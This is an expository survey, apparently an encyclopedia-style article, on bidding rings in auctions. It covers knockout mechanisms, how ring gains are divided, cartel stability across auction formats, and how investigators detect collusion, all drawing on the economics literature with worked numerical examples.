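# Collusion and Resale Among Bidders in Auctions

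## How bidding rings work and what they gain

A bidding ring is a group of bidders who agree not to compete with each other in an auction. One member buys the item for less than it would have cost if they had competed, the ring decides who keeps it, and the members share the savings. Dealers have formed rings at sales of antiques, used machinery and real estate. Contractors also form rings when bidding for jobs that go to the lowest bidder, in which case the ring tries to keep the price high.

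Nobody knows how common rings are, because only the ones that get caught leave a record. Graham and Marshall (1987), in *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions*, drew on interviews with ring members and with auctioneers who fight them. They report a retired auctioneer's remark that in 40 years he had never attended a sale without a ring. That is an anecdote, but their account does show how little organisation a ring needs. Strangers at a local estate sale may start talking, discover that they want the same things, and agree not to bid against each other.

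Such agreements are usually illegal. *Auctions and Bid Rigging* (Hendricks, McAfee and Williams, 2014) lists the United States, the European Union and China among the many jurisdictions that generally prohibit them. Joint bidding is sometimes lawful, as in the federal offshore lease sales that *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse* (Hendricks, Porter and Tan, 2003) studies.

### Auction formats and private values

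A ring's potential gain depends on the rules of the auction in which it colludes, called the target auction. Three formats matter most. One is the English auction, in which the price rises openly until only one bidder remains. Theorists often simplify this to a version in which the price rises continuously and each bidder holds down a button for as long as she is willing to pay the current price. The sale ends when the winner's last rival releases the button, and the winner pays the price at that moment.

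In a second-price auction, also called a Vickrey auction, bidders submit sealed bids. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In a first-price auction, the bids are also sealed, but the winner pays her own bid. In either auction, the seller may set a reserve price, the lowest price at which she will sell. If only one bidder in a second-price auction bids above the reserve price, that bidder pays the reserve price.

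Most of the theory of rings assumes private values, which means that each bidder knows what the item is worth to her and wouldn't change her mind if she learned what the other bidders know. A collector who wants a painting for her own wall and has no plans to sell it comes close to this. An offshore oil tract is an example of what economists call common values. The oil is worth much the same to every company, and each has only its own geologists' estimate to go on.

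With private values and without collusion or resale, a bidder in a second-price auction can do no better than bid exactly what the item is worth to her, which is called value bidding. This is because her bid determines whether she wins but does not affect what she pays. Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* gives the example of a winner who bids 10 when the highest losing bid is 8. She pays 8, and would have paid the same if she had bid 9 or 50.

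A bidder who values an item at 80 cannot gain by bidding more or less than 80. If she bids 110, the result changes only when the highest rival bid is between 80 and 110, and then she pays more for the item than it is worth to her. If she bids 70, the result changes only when the highest rival bid is between 70 and 80, and then she loses an item she could have bought at a profit. Bidding her value is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that no alternative beats it, whatever the others bid. An auction in which honest bidding is dominant is called dominant-strategy truthful. The same reasoning applies to the English auction, where value bidding means staying in until the price reaches one's own value and then dropping out.

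In a first-price auction, a bidder who offers her full value gains nothing even if she wins, so she bids less, by an amount that depends on what she expects from her rivals. Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, solved a simple case with N bidders, where each one's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some common maximum. In equilibrium, meaning that no bidder can gain by changing her strategy alone, each bids (N − 1)/N of her value, which is half with two bidders and nine tenths with ten. Vickrey also showed that the average price in this case is the same as in an English auction. The choice of format may therefore matter little to a seller whose bidders compete, but it matters much more if they collude.

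Vickrey's argument that bidders should bid their values expressly assumes that they do not collude. Graham and Marshall argue that the result holds when bidders choose only what to bid, and fails when they can do other things too. Those other things include making agreements and reselling the item. A bidder who expects resale may pay more than the item is worth to her and then sell it, or stay out of the auction and buy it later. *Collusion via Resale* (Garratt, Tröger and Zheng, 2009) shows that resale can even let one bidder win an English auction unopposed and share the gains with the others, without a binding agreement.

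### Ann, Ben and Cara

Three people attend an English auction. Ann values the item at 100, Ben at 80 and Cara at 60. If they compete, Cara drops out at 60 and Ben at 80, and Ann buys for 80. She gains 20, the difference between her value and the price. Ben and Cara gain nothing. A second-price auction gives the same result, since the second-highest bid is Ben's 80.

Now suppose Ann and Ben form a ring without Cara. They agree that only Ben will bid, which makes him the designated bidder. Cara drops out at 60 as before, and Ben buys the item for 60.

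The ring then holds its own private auction, the knockout, to settle who keeps the item. Ben stays in up to 80 and Ann outlasts him, so she pays the knockout price of 80 into the ring. Ben takes back the 60 he spent at the target auction, and the two split the remaining 20 equally. Such payments between members, made outside the seller's auction, are called side payments.

Ann paid 80 for an item worth 100 to her and got 10 back, so her profit is 30. It would have been 20 if she and Ben had competed. Ben makes 10 instead of nothing. Together they make 20 more than they would have by competing, and this difference is the collusive gain. It comes entirely from the seller, who receives 60 instead of 80. Cara is no worse off, because she loses the auction either way.

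Ann ends up with the item in both cases, so the ring moves money without changing who gets the goods. Graham and Marshall find the same equality in their general model, where the ring's expected gain at a given reserve price equals the seller's expected loss. Hendricks, McAfee and Williams explain that a ring at an English auction bids up to the highest value among its members, just as that member would have done alone, so an outsider who beats the ring pays the same price she would have paid without it.

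Vickrey described a similar arrangement in 1961. He worried that the top bidder and a dishonest agent of the seller might show the second bidder the winning bid and pay him to keep quiet, so that the price fell to the third-highest bid, which is Cara's 60 in the example. He thought this kind of corruption would be a serious disadvantage of the second-price method if sellers could not prevent it.

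### Which rings gain anything

Suppose Ben and Cara form the ring instead, and Ann stays outside. Cara doesn't bid. Ben drops out at 80, and Ann buys at that price, as she would have without the ring. Ben and Cara have no item and no savings to share, because they suppressed only Cara's bid, which would not have set the price.

A ring of Ann and Cara does no better. Ann wins, but she still pays 80 because Ben is outside the ring and bids against her. To lower the price, a ring must include both the winner and the bidder who would otherwise set the price, so that the second can hold back. These are the two bidders with the highest values.

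If all three join, the ring is all-inclusive. No outsider bids against it, so it pays only the reserve price. With a reserve price of 20, Ann wins the knockout at 80, and the members divide the difference of 60.

| Who is in the ring | Seller receives | Ann gains | Ben gains | Cara gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann and Ben | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Ben and Cara | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
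| Ann and Cara | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| All three, reserve price 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

One formula covers every row. At an English or second-price auction, the most a ring can gain is r − m, or zero if that is negative, where r is the second-highest value inside the ring and m is the larger of the reserve price and the highest value outside the ring. For Ann and Ben, r is 80 and m is 60, so the most they can gain is 20. For Ben and Cara, r is 60 and m is 100, so they can gain nothing. A reserve price of 70 would cut Ann and Ben's maximum gain to 10, because Ben would have to pay 70 no matter how early Cara dropped out.

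Small rings therefore gain nothing from most sales. If N bidders draw their values from the same distribution, a ring of K of them holds the two highest values with probability K(K − 1)/[N(N − 1)]. Among ten bidders, a ring of two holds both in one sale in 45, a ring of five in about 22 per cent of sales, and a ring of nine in 80 per cent. This helps explain why, as Graham and Marshall report from their interviews, rings invite anyone they expect to be a serious competitor, and two rings at the same auction invariably merge.

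### Three problems every ring must solve

The example is simple because everyone's value is known, whereas real bidders know only their own. A ring has to find out which member values the item most, divide the gain in a way members will accept, and stop members from bidding for themselves.

Finding the right member can be worth the whole of the gain. Suppose Ben buys for 60 and simply keeps the item. He gains 20 and Ann gains nothing, which adds up to 20 between them, precisely what they would have earned by competing. All the ring has achieved is to move the item from the person who values it at 100 to the person who values it at 80. If they toss a coin for it, the average collusive gain is 10, half of what a working knockout would bring. Asking people outright is not much use either, because a member who can get the item cheaply by naming a high value has every reason to name one. (With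 common values this difficulty disappears, since it makes no difference which member ends up with the item.)

The knockout is meant to reveal what the item is worth to each member, but the way the ring divides the money can encourage members to overbid. In the example, Ben receives half of the amount by which the knockout price exceeds 60. If he stays in until 90 instead of 80, Ann pays 90, the ring has 30 to divide, and Ben receives 15 instead of 10. This is risky because he does not know where Ann will stop. If he outlasts her at 100, he must pay 100 for an item worth 80 to him, and even with his half share of 20 he gains nothing overall. He may still be tempted to overbid, and the formal knockout rules that theorists have proposed are largely attempts to remove that temptation.

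Equal shares also attract people who contribute nothing. Suppose a fourth bidder, Dan, values the item at 10. Adding him to the ring would not lower the price, but an equal three-way split would cut each share of the 20 from 10 to less than 7. Graham and Marshall report that rings deal with such free riders by forming rings within rings.

A member who secretly bids against the ring at an English auction has little to gain, at least while the sale is going on. Suppose the ring lets Ann do the bidding and Ben secretly sends a friend to bid for him. Ann will stay in until 100, just as she would have without a ring, so Ben can win only by paying more than the item is worth to him. In *Bidding Rings and the Design of Anti-Collusion Measures for Auctions and Procurements*, Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues describe a simple rule that members can follow without discussing their values beforehand.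 While one member is bidding, no other member bids, but if he drops out, another may take over. If Cara had valued the item at 90, Ben would have stopped at 80 and Ann could have taken over.

That argument applies to cheating during the bidding, but less well to cheating afterwards. If Ben buys the item for 60 on the ring's behalf, he can make 20 by keeping it but only 10 by handing it to the knockout. If Ann buys it instead, she can refuse to pay Ben his share. A ring that has broken the law can hardly sue either of them, so it must rely on trust or the prospect of the next sale.

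In a first-price auction, a ring member can profit by cheating in the bidding itself. Suppose Cara doesn't know about the ring and bids 40, two thirds of her value, following Vickrey's formula for three bidders. By the same formula, Ann would have bid about 67 in open competition, and the ring gains only if she bids less. Suppose she bids 45. Ben can then bid 46 and win an item worth 80 to him, a gain of 34, whereas his half of the ring's saving would have been about 11. The lower bid that creates the ring's saving also lets Ben win at a low price.

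*Bidder collusion* (Marshall and Marx, 2006) makes this intuition more rigorous for rings that do not include every bidder. If a ring can recommend bids and arrange side payments but cannot control what its members bid, it can eliminate all competition among them at a second-price auction, though not at a first-price auction.

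## Rings in second-price and English auctions: choosing a buyer and dividing the gain

Ann and Ben's knockout gave Ben a reason to overbid. Graham and Marshall proposed a knockout that removes this temptation by fixing each member's share before anyone bids. It takes place before the target auction and relies on a ring centre, someone outside the auction who acts as the ring's go-between and banker.

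### The knockout before the sale

The procedure has four steps.

1. The centre pays each of the K ring members the same fixed sum, P.
2. Each member gives the centre a sealed report of what the item is worth to her.
3. The centre names the member with the highest report as the sole bidder and advises her to bid that amount at the target auction. The other members bid zero or stay away.
4. If the sole bidder wins, she pays the seller as usual. If the ring's second-highest report is above the price she paid, she also pays the centre the difference.

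In a ring of Ann and Ben, Ann reports 100 and Ben reports 80, so Ann goes to the sale. Cara pushes the price up to 60. Ann pays the seller 60 and the centre another 20, so the item costs her 80, as it would have in open competition. But she and Ben have each received P.

Honest reporting is a dominant strategy here for the same reason that bidding one's value is in an ordinary second-price auction. The winner pays a total equal to the highest of the other members' reports, the outsiders' bids and the reserve price. Her own report affects whether she gets the item but not how much she pays for it, and she keeps P whatever she reports.

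The English version works the same way, except that a second member makes sham bids so that the seller learns nothing about the ring from where the bidding stops.

Graham and Marshall set P = E(δ)/K, so the centre breaks even on average. Here δ is the ring's gain from a single sale, which is r − m from the earlier formula, or zero if that is negative, and E(δ) is the average of δ over the bidders' possible values.

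Suppose there are only two bidders, both in the ring, and no reserve price. Each bidder's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If they compete, the price is the lower of the two values, which averages 1/3. The ring pays the seller nothing, so its average gain is 1/3 and P is 1/6.

A bidder with value v who competes wins with probability v, the chance that her rival's value is below hers. When she wins, she pays v/2 on average, so her expected profit is v × (v − v/2), or v²/2. In the ring, she has the same chance of getting the item and pays the same for it on average, but she also receives P, so her expected profit is v²/2 + 1/6. If her value is 0.5, she expects about 0.29 in the ring, compared with 0.125 if she competes.

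The centre bears the risk. In this example, it pays out 1/3 before every sale and collects the lower of the two reports afterwards. It gains about 0.27 when the values are 0.9 and 0.6, and loses about 0.23 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. On average, it loses money in five sales out of nine and recovers the losses in the other four. *Collusion enforcement* (2022) calls this agent an external, risk-neutral "budget-breaker", meaning an outsider who can absorb the shortfalls and does not mind the uncertainty. An illegal ring may have trouble finding one it can trust.

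### Why members join, and whether they stay in line

A member loses nothing by joining. If she ends up with the item, it costs her what it would have cost in competition. If she doesn't, she would have earned nothing by competing either. Either way, she also gets P. She can't do better by staying out and letting the others collude, because the ring's sole bidder will bid as high against her as that member would have bid without a ring.

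The incentive not to break ranks is weaker, because the knockout removes the profit from cheating but doesn't penalise it. Suppose Ann reports zero to the centre and then bids secretly at the sale. Ben, now the ring's sole bidder, stays in until 80, and Ann buys at that price. She gains nothing by cheating, since she pays the same total of 80 as if she had been honest and keeps P either way. But the ring loses its 20, and the centre is left with a loss. The ring therefore relies on members not to harm it when they are indifferent between cheating and honesty.

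Even this depends on the ring sending the member with the highest value. If it had picked Ben by rotation, Ann could outbid him at 80 and make 20 for herself. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, Ben could deter her by bidding 200, since he would still pay only the second-highest bid, but he would lose money if an outsider bid 150. Von Ungern-Sternberg (1988), in *Cartel Stability in Sealed Bid Second Price Auctions*, concluded that these auctions make collusion much easier even when the designated winner is not the member who values the item most.

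The fourth step of the knockout is weak in practice because the ring needs to know who won and at what price. Marshall and Marx replace it with a charge that the ring can calculate and collect before the sale. The member with the highest report pays the profit that a bidder with the second-highest report, r, could expect to make as the ring's sole bidder. If all N bidders draw their values from the same distribution and F(x) is the chance that a value is below x, the charge is the integral of F(x)^(N − K) from the lowest possible value up to r.

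With a ring of two, one outsider and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the charge is r²/2. If r is 0.6, the sole bidder pays 0.18. Under Graham and Marshall's rule she would pay 0.6 minus the outsider's value whenever the difference was positive, which also averages 0.18. Collecting the money in advance also prevents her from refusing to pay once she has the item.

Neither version requires the ring to face a known number of lone outsiders. Leyton-Brown, Tennenholtz and colleagues remark in *Collusion in Unrepeated, First-Price Auctions with an Uncertain Number of Participants* that Graham and Marshall's procedure extends directly to auctions with several rings and an unknown number of bidders.

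### Larger rings pay each member more

A ring of three among five bidders gains when it holds the two highest values, which by the earlier formula happens in 30 per cent of sales. The table gives averages for five bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with no reserve price.

| Ring members | Chance that the ring gains | Seller's revenue | P | Each member's profit, including P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
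| None | – | 0.667 | – | 0.033 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.650 | 0.008 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.600 | 0.022 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.467 | 0.050 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 100% | 0 | 0.133 | 0.167 |

A ring of two gains its members little. Each member's profit rises most when the last outsider joins, because even one outsider can keep the price well above zero. It doubles at that point, even though the ring must divide its gain among one more person.

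Graham and Marshall prove that a member's expected profit rises with the size of the ring for any distribution of values, as long as the reserve price stays the same, though a seller who expects a large ring has reason to raise it. Biran and Forges (2009), in *Core-stable bidding rings*, cite a related result by Waehrer for auctions in which several rings compete. In a second-price auction, members of larger rings each do at least as well as members of smaller ones, but in a first-price auction members of smaller rings have the advantage.

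### Doing without the banker

Graham and Marshall's side payments balance only on average (ex ante). Mailath and Zemsky (1991), in *Collusion in second price auctions with heterogeneous bidders*, showed that a ring can always get the item to the member who values it most with side payments that sum to zero in every sale (ex post budget balance). Nobody has to cover the ring's shortfalls with their own money.

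Asker (2010), in *A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel*, explains that a very simple knockout is enough when the members' values all come from the same distribution. Each member submits a sealed bid before the target auction. The highest bidder pays her bid, which the losers split equally, and she is the only member who goes to the auction.

In the two-bidder example, each member bids a third of her value. To check this, suppose one member does so. If the other has value v but bids as though it were z, she wins with probability z and pays z/3. Otherwise she receives a third of her rival's value. Her expected profit is z(v − z/3) + (1 − z²)/6, which is highest when z equals v. It is then v²/2 + 1/6, the same as in Graham and Marshall's knockout. If the values are 0.9 and 0.6, the winner pays the loser 0.3, and no one else handles any money.

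The drawback is that members no longer have a dominant strategy, so each must work out her bid from what she expects the others to do. But writing the rules requires no knowledge of the distribution of values, whereas Graham and Marshall's centre has to estimate the average gain to set P.

Biran and Forges describe a more general scheme, which goes back to Arrow and to d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet. Each member receives the profit that the others can expect given her report, and she helps to fund the others' payments, which are calculated in the same way. Each member then does best to report honestly if the others do. In the two-bidder example, the winner pays the loser half the difference between the squares of their reports, which is 0.225 for values of 0.9 and 0.6. The payment varies from sale to sale, but a member with value v again expects v²/2 + 1/6.

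### Groups that might leave

A ring could satisfy each member individually and still lose several who decide to leave together. A division of the gain is called stable, or in the core, if no group of members could earn more on its own. Mailath and Zemsky showed that every ring in a second-price auction with private values has such a division.

Biran and Forges give a short proof for an all-inclusive ring with identically distributed values and equal shares. A breakaway group earns something only when one of its members has the highest value of all the bidders. If two of five members leave, that happens in 40 per cent of sales. Even if they then got the item for nothing, they would earn on average only 40 per cent of what the full ring earns with no reserve price, which their equal shares already give them. In practice they would have to pay for the item, so they do worse by leaving.

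This result applies to members who commit themselves before they know their own values. It may cover contractors who agree to collude before they have seen a project's specifications, but not a dealer who has already inspected the goods. Tan and Yilankaya, in *Ratifiability of Efficient Collusive Mechanisms in Second-Price Auctions with Participation Costs*, show that the difference can matter when bidders incur a cost to take part in the auction. Members who know their values will then not ratify the standard knockouts. A bidder with a high value can gain by refusing to join, because the others infer from her refusal that they are likely to lose and may as well save the participation cost.

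The result also does not cover members who stay in the ring and collude inside it. In the all-inclusive ring of Ann, Ben and Cara, with a reserve price of 20, Ann should pay the centre 60, the difference between Ben's report of 80 and the reserve price. If Ben privately agrees with Ann to report nothing, Cara's 60 becomes the second-highest report and Ann pays only 40. She and Ben can then share the 20 she saves at the centre's expense. The knockout is itself a kind of second-price auction, so members can collude against the centre in the same way that the ring colludes against the seller. Graham and Marshall acknowledge the problem and say that such agreements apparently occur.

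A further condition is that losing bidders don't care who wins. Biran and Forges construct a first-price example with three firms in which they do care. Two of the firms lose 9 between them if all three compete, because each is hurt when a rival gets the item. If the two combine, one of them bids for both, and the third firm fears that partner so much that it pushes the price from 10 to 12. The two then lose 10 instead of 9.

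All of this theory also assumes that the ring can make its members pay. *Collusion enforcement* points out that Graham and Marshall, and Mailath and Zemsky, set enforcement aside to focus on how the ring learns its members' values.

### Members who are not alike

Equal payments make sense when no one can tell in advance which members are likely to have high values. Members of real rings often can tell, and equal payments would still give free riders like Dan a full share.

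Mailath and Zemsky showed that if a ring must pay everyone the same, it may do better to leave a weak bidder out. Suppose there is no reserve price, two strong bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a third bidder's value never exceeds 0.1. The two strong bidders can expect to gain about 0.287 from colluding, or 0.143 each. Including the third raises the total to 0.337 but lowers each share to 0.112, because the weak bidder's share is more than twice the 0.05 she adds. If the ring can pay unequal amounts, it should include her. She would accept 0.03, leaving the other two with about 0.153 each.

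Asker wrote in 2010 that Mailath and Zemsky's method for setting payments among unequal ring members depends heavily on the exact distribution of each member's value, and that he knew of no set of bidding rules that would put it into practice.

Real rings have used a cruder method, the nested knockout. In 1919, when rings were still legal in Britain, 81 London booksellers formed one at the sale of the Ruxley Lodge library. Asker recounts that they held successive knockouts with 81, 24, 15 and finally 8 participants. Everyone in a round shared its proceeds equally, and the more successful bidders went on to the next. The dealers had paid £3,161 at the library sale, and the knockouts raised a further £10,292.

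Graham and Marshall use an all-inclusive ring of four to show how this affects the shares. Net of the reserve price, the item is worth 10, 7, 6 and 2 to the members, who all know these figures. In the first round the price rises to 2, where the member who values the item least drops out, and all four share that 2 equally. The remaining three share the rise from 2 to 6, and the last two share the rise from 6 to 7. The winner pays 7, less her shares from each round, for an item worth 10 to her.

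| Value above the reserve price | Nested knockout | One knockout with equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.33 | 4.75 |
| 7 | 2.33 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 1.83 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.75 |

The nested payoffs equal what game theorists call the Shapley value. A member's Shapley value is the amount she adds to the ring's profit when she joins, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time. The weakest member lowers the price only if she joins after the other three, because otherwise a stronger bidder is still competing against the ring. She joins last in a quarter of the orders and then saves the ring 2, so her Shapley value is 0.5. Equal shares would give her more than three times as much.

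*Differential Payments within a Bidder Coalition and the Shapley Value* (Graham, Marshall and Richard, 1990) studies nested knockouts and finds that the expected payments equal the Shapley value in many settings. But the nested knockout pays members according to their bids, so when members know only their own values, a member can claim a larger share by pretending to be a stronger bidder than she is.

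### Why knockout bids run above value

Bidders are tempted to overbid, as Ben is, in any knockout whose losers receive more when they bid more. They still have nothing to gain by bidding below their values, for the usual second-price reasons, so the extra incentive leads them to bid above their values.

The two-bidder ring has bought the item for nothing and now holds a second-price knockout, with the knockout price split equally. The loser's bid sets that price, so she receives half of her own bid. In equilibrium, each member bids (1 + 2v)/3, which is her value v plus a third of the distance between v and 1. At that bid, the extra money from a higher losing bid balances the risk of winning at a loss. A member with a value of 0.4 bids 0.6. A member with a value of 0 bids 1/3, because she is certain to lose and a higher losing bid earns her more.

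The inflated bids don't harm the ring. Both members inflate by the same rule, so the item still goes to the one who values it more, and a member with value v still expects v²/2 + 1/6. Deltas (2002), in *Determining damages from the operation of bidding rings*, finds more generally that when the knockout is held after the sale and members have independent private values, their payoffs don't depend on whether the knockout is first-price or second-price, or on how the ring shares the money.

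Overbidding makes the knockout price a poor estimate of the price that open competition would have produced. In the example, the knockout price averages 5/9, while the competitive price would have averaged 1/3. A court that calculated damages as the knockout price minus the target price would therefore overstate the seller's loss by two thirds. Deltas concludes that neither the knockout price nor the winner's total payment is an unbiased measure of what the item would have fetched without the ring.

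He also finds that overbidding increases with the dispersion of bidders' values. In the two-bidder case, the knockout price is too high by about 4 on average if values are spread evenly between 80 and 100, and by about 22 if they are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Working backwards from the bids can correct the error. In the original example, a losing bid of 0.6 implies a value of 0.4, which is what the seller would have received. But this requires an estimate of how values are distributed and a model of how ring members bid.

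When the knockout comes before the sale, overbidding in it can hurt people outside the ring and occasionally the ring itself. Asker analyses a ring of stamp dealers whose winning knockout bid became the limit for the ring's agent at an English auction, and whose side payments rose with members' bids. He proves that every member bids above her value unless she has the highest possible value. Suppose the strongest member values a lot at 80 but has bid 90, and the strongest outsider values it at 85. The ring buys the lot for 85, whereas in open competition the outsider would have bought it for 80. The seller gains 5, the outsider loses a profit of 5, and the ring pays 5 more than the lot is worth to its strongest member, before side payments. If the outsider's value were 95 instead, she would win but pay 90 rather than 80.

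Asker shows that the knockout winner would stop bidding too early if the choice were left to her. Suppose she values the lot at 80, the other member's knockout bid was 90, and she must pay that member half the difference between 90 and the target price. At a target price of 70 she pays 70 to the seller and 10 to the other member, a total of 80, so she drops out there. Another member could then secretly send an agent to buy the lot for little more than 70. Tying the ring's limit to the winning knockout bid removes that opportunity, and Asker suggests that it may also discourage outsiders from entering the auction.

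## Rings in first-price auctions and rings that cannot pay their members

Graham and Marshall's knockout works because the designated bidder can bid her full value without raising the price. In a first-price auction she has to bid low, which let Ben beat Ann's 45 with 46 and make 34. Ann could promise him 34 to stay out, but the item would then cost her 79, more than she would have paid by competing.

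Robinson (1985), in *Collusion and the Choice of Auction*, concluded that rings are stable in open ascending auctions but not in sealed-bid auctions where the winner pays her bid. He suggested that this may help explain why sellers use sealed bids so often. Leyton-Brown and colleagues note that he concentrated on rings whose members report their values honestly, which leaves out the problem of finding the member who values the item most.

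### Recommending bids and controlling them

Marshall and Marx study both problems in one model. Each member knows only its own value, and at least one bidder stays outside the ring. The ring can collect payments before the auction, and the seller reveals nothing afterwards. A weaker ring can only recommend bids to its members, while a stronger one controls their bids, for example by submitting them itself or by keeping all but one member away from the auction.

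| What the ring can do | Second-price auction | First-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend bids | Ends all competition among members | Cannot end it |
| Control bids | Ends it | Ends it, if members gain by joining |
| Control members' own bids but not those of stand-ins | Ends it | Cannot end it |
| Recommend bids and base payments on who won | Ends it | Ends it |

A ring that only recommends bids has difficulty in a first-price auction because each instruction gives a member a new reason to disobey. Suppose the centre tells Ann to bid 45, her best bid against the outsiders alone, and tells Ben to stay out. Ben would rather bid 46. To discourage him, the centre must have Ann bid more, say 70. But if Ann knows that no other member is bidding, 70 is more than she needs, and she will go back to 45. Another member must therefore bid just below 70 to keep her from lowering her bid. Marshall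 and Marx prove that such a ring always places at least two serious bids, and that its two highest bids are sometimes as close together as the rules allow.

In one of their examples, with the numbers multiplied by 100, two members each value the item at 100 and an outsider values it at less than 80. Bids must be multiples of 10. If the members compete, their best outcome is that both bid 90 and the winner makes 10. The centre can improve on this by choosing at random among three plans: both bid 80, one bids 80 and the other 90, or both bid 90. It also chooses at random who takes which role and who wins a tie.

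A member told to bid 80 wins one time in three if she obeys, and then makes 20. If she bids 90, she wins two times in three but makes only 10. Her expected profit is 6.7 either way, so she has no reason to disobey. Together the members average 13.3 per sale instead of 10. If the ring controlled their bids, they could win at 80 every time and make 20.

This gain depends on the large steps between bids. Lopomo, Marx and Sun (2011), in *Bidder collusion at first-price auctions*, found that in simple settings a ring that cannot control bids gains nothing in a first-price auction. Their numerical examples suggest the same is true in some more complicated settings.

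Investigators can look for the predicted close bids. Competitors who know one another's values may also bid close together, but only at the top, where the strongest bidder offers just enough to beat the second. A close pair of losing bids is harder to explain this way. Marshall and Marx point to a US Forest Service timber sale from the late 1980s with a reserve price of $27,208. The top two bids were $129,240 and $70,000, and the next two were $46,800 and $46,480. Among 434 sealed-bid sales in the same region between 1983 and 1992, 43 had two bids within 1 per cent of each other and at least 20 per cent above the reserve price. Some bids will fall this close by chance, and Marshall and Marx left a fuller analysis to later research.

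### When the ring controls its members' bids

A ring that controls bids can keep all but its strongest member from bidding in a first-price auction. Bidders will join, however, only if that member's expected profit against the outsiders exceeds what all the members together would have earned by competing. Theorists usually have to check this condition numerically. Marshall and Marx confirm it for a ring of two facing one outsider, with values uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

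The doubt arises partly because outsiders get some of the gain. If Cara valued the item at 70 instead of 60, she would bid about 47 and beat Ann's 45, although Ann would have outbid her in open competition. Hendricks and colleagues point out that a bidder may therefore do better outside the ring than inside it, which cannot happen at an English auction.

Marshall and Marx assume that outsiders know how many bids the ring has suppressed, which is odd if the ring is secret. Leyton-Brown and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, the seller announces how many bidders are taking part, but outsiders don't know whether any of them represents a ring. When weak members stay away, the announced number falls and the remaining bidders offer less. Under Vickrey's formula for a simple case, a bidder offers nine tenths of her value against nine rivals but four fifths against four. The item still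 goes to the bidder who values it most, and members and outsiders both gain at the seller's expense.

A member can undermine these schemes by sending a stand-in to bid under another name, even if the ring controls the member's own bid. Marshall and Marx prove that when members can do this, a ring in a first-price auction cannot end competition among them. If the centre can also place a bid of its own, controlling members' bids gives the ring no advantage over recommending them. Leyton-Brown and colleagues show that undetected stand-ins also disrupt their procedure.

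Marshall and Marx report that a ring that can only recommend bids can end all competition among its members, even in a first-price auction, by basing payments on the winner's identity. The centre could, for example, hold a deposit from each member and keep it if the wrong member wins. Learning the price or the losing bids as well would not help the ring.

The auction format may matter less in practice than in theory. Agranov and Yariv's *Collusion through communication in auctions* found in the laboratory that talk and payments between bidders had similar effects across formats.

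### Strong and weak cartels

The recommending ring can make side payments but cannot control its members' bids. Some rings have the opposite problem, since side payments may help the authorities detect them. McAfee and McMillan (1992), in *Bidding rings*, study rings that can control their members' bids, and call such a ring a strong cartel if it can make side payments and a weak cartel if it cannot. Their main results concern all-inclusive rings at a first-price auction, with private values drawn from the same distribution.

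A strong cartel in effect auctions the item again among its members. Hendricks and colleagues explain that it can use the simple knockout Asker describes, with the losers sharing the amount by which the winning knockout bid exceeds the reserve price. An all-inclusive strong cartel pays only the reserve price in either format, so a seller facing one gains nothing by switching from a second-price to a first-price auction.

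A weak cartel cannot pay a member to step aside. McAfee and McMillan prove that, for a large class of distributions of bidders' values, such a cartel can do no better than identical bids. Every member whose value is above the reserve price bids the reserve price, the others stay out, and the seller picks a winner at random.

The table compares the outcomes for two bidders with uniform values and no reserve price.

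| | Expected profit with value v | Average profit per bidder | Average value of the winner | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | v²/2 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Weak cartel | v/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Strong cartel | v²/2 + 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

The weak cartel keeps the whole price that the seller would have received under competition, but it loses part of this gain when the item goes to a member who values it less, which happens half the time with two members. With n bidders, the average total profit is 1/(n + 1) in competition, 1/2 in a weak cartel and n/(n + 1) in a strong one. The weak cartel's gain over competition is therefore half the strong cartel's, whatever the number of members.

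If the weak cartel tried to do better by favouring members who report high values, every member would report a high value unless doing so cost money. The only cost the ring can impose is a higher bid, which goes to the seller.

This cost is too high whenever (1 − F(v))/f(v) falls as v rises, where f is the density of values, which measures how common each value is. Let Q(v) be the probability that a member with value v gets the item. If members report honestly and one with a value of zero earns nothing, the average profit per member is the average of Q(v) × (1 − F(v))/f(v). With uniform values, the second factor is 1 − v, so the ring would like to give the best chances to members with low values. But members would then understate their values to improve their chances, so the best the ring can do while keeping reports honest is to give everyone the same chance.

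Members with high values have the least reason to join. In the uniform case, the expected payoff from colluding, v/2, is never below the expected payoff from competing, v²/2, but the two are equal when v is 1. A bidder with that value can compete and always win, paying 1/2 on average, or collude and win half the time, paying nothing.

Condorelli's *Weak Cartels at Standard Auctions* studies bidders who already know their values and can sign binding agreements. Without side payments, they can make some members better off than under competition and none worse off if and only if the density of values is not strictly decreasing. The density is strictly decreasing if, for example, the chance that a value is below x is the square root of x. Identical bids still give a member of a two-bidder ring with value v an expected profit of v/2, but competition gives her two thirds of v^1.5, which is more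 if v is above 9/16. A quarter of bidders have such values and would refuse to join. The ring would not gain on average either, since the mean profit per bidder is 1/6 with or without it. Che, Condorelli and Kim (2018), in *Weak cartels and collusion-proof auctions*, use a similar condition to look for auctions that resist weak cartels.

Identical bids are also hard to enforce and easy to notice. A member with a value of 0.8 expects 0.4 from an equal chance at the item, but she can be sure of winning it by bidding slightly more than the others. McAfee and McMillan's ring can prevent this because it controls the bids. Hendricks and colleagues write that identical bidding became much less common after the US Federal Trade Commission prosecuted many cases in the mid-twentieth century.

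### Taking turns and trading favours

Bidders who meet repeatedly can use future auctions to punish a ring member who cheats or reward one who steps aside. Zhang (2022), in *Collusion enforcement in repeated first-price auctions*, studies a ring of all the bidders, who can talk and pay each other but cannot verify each other's values, control bids or enforce payments. If a member breaks the bidding agreement or withholds a payment, collusion ends permanently.

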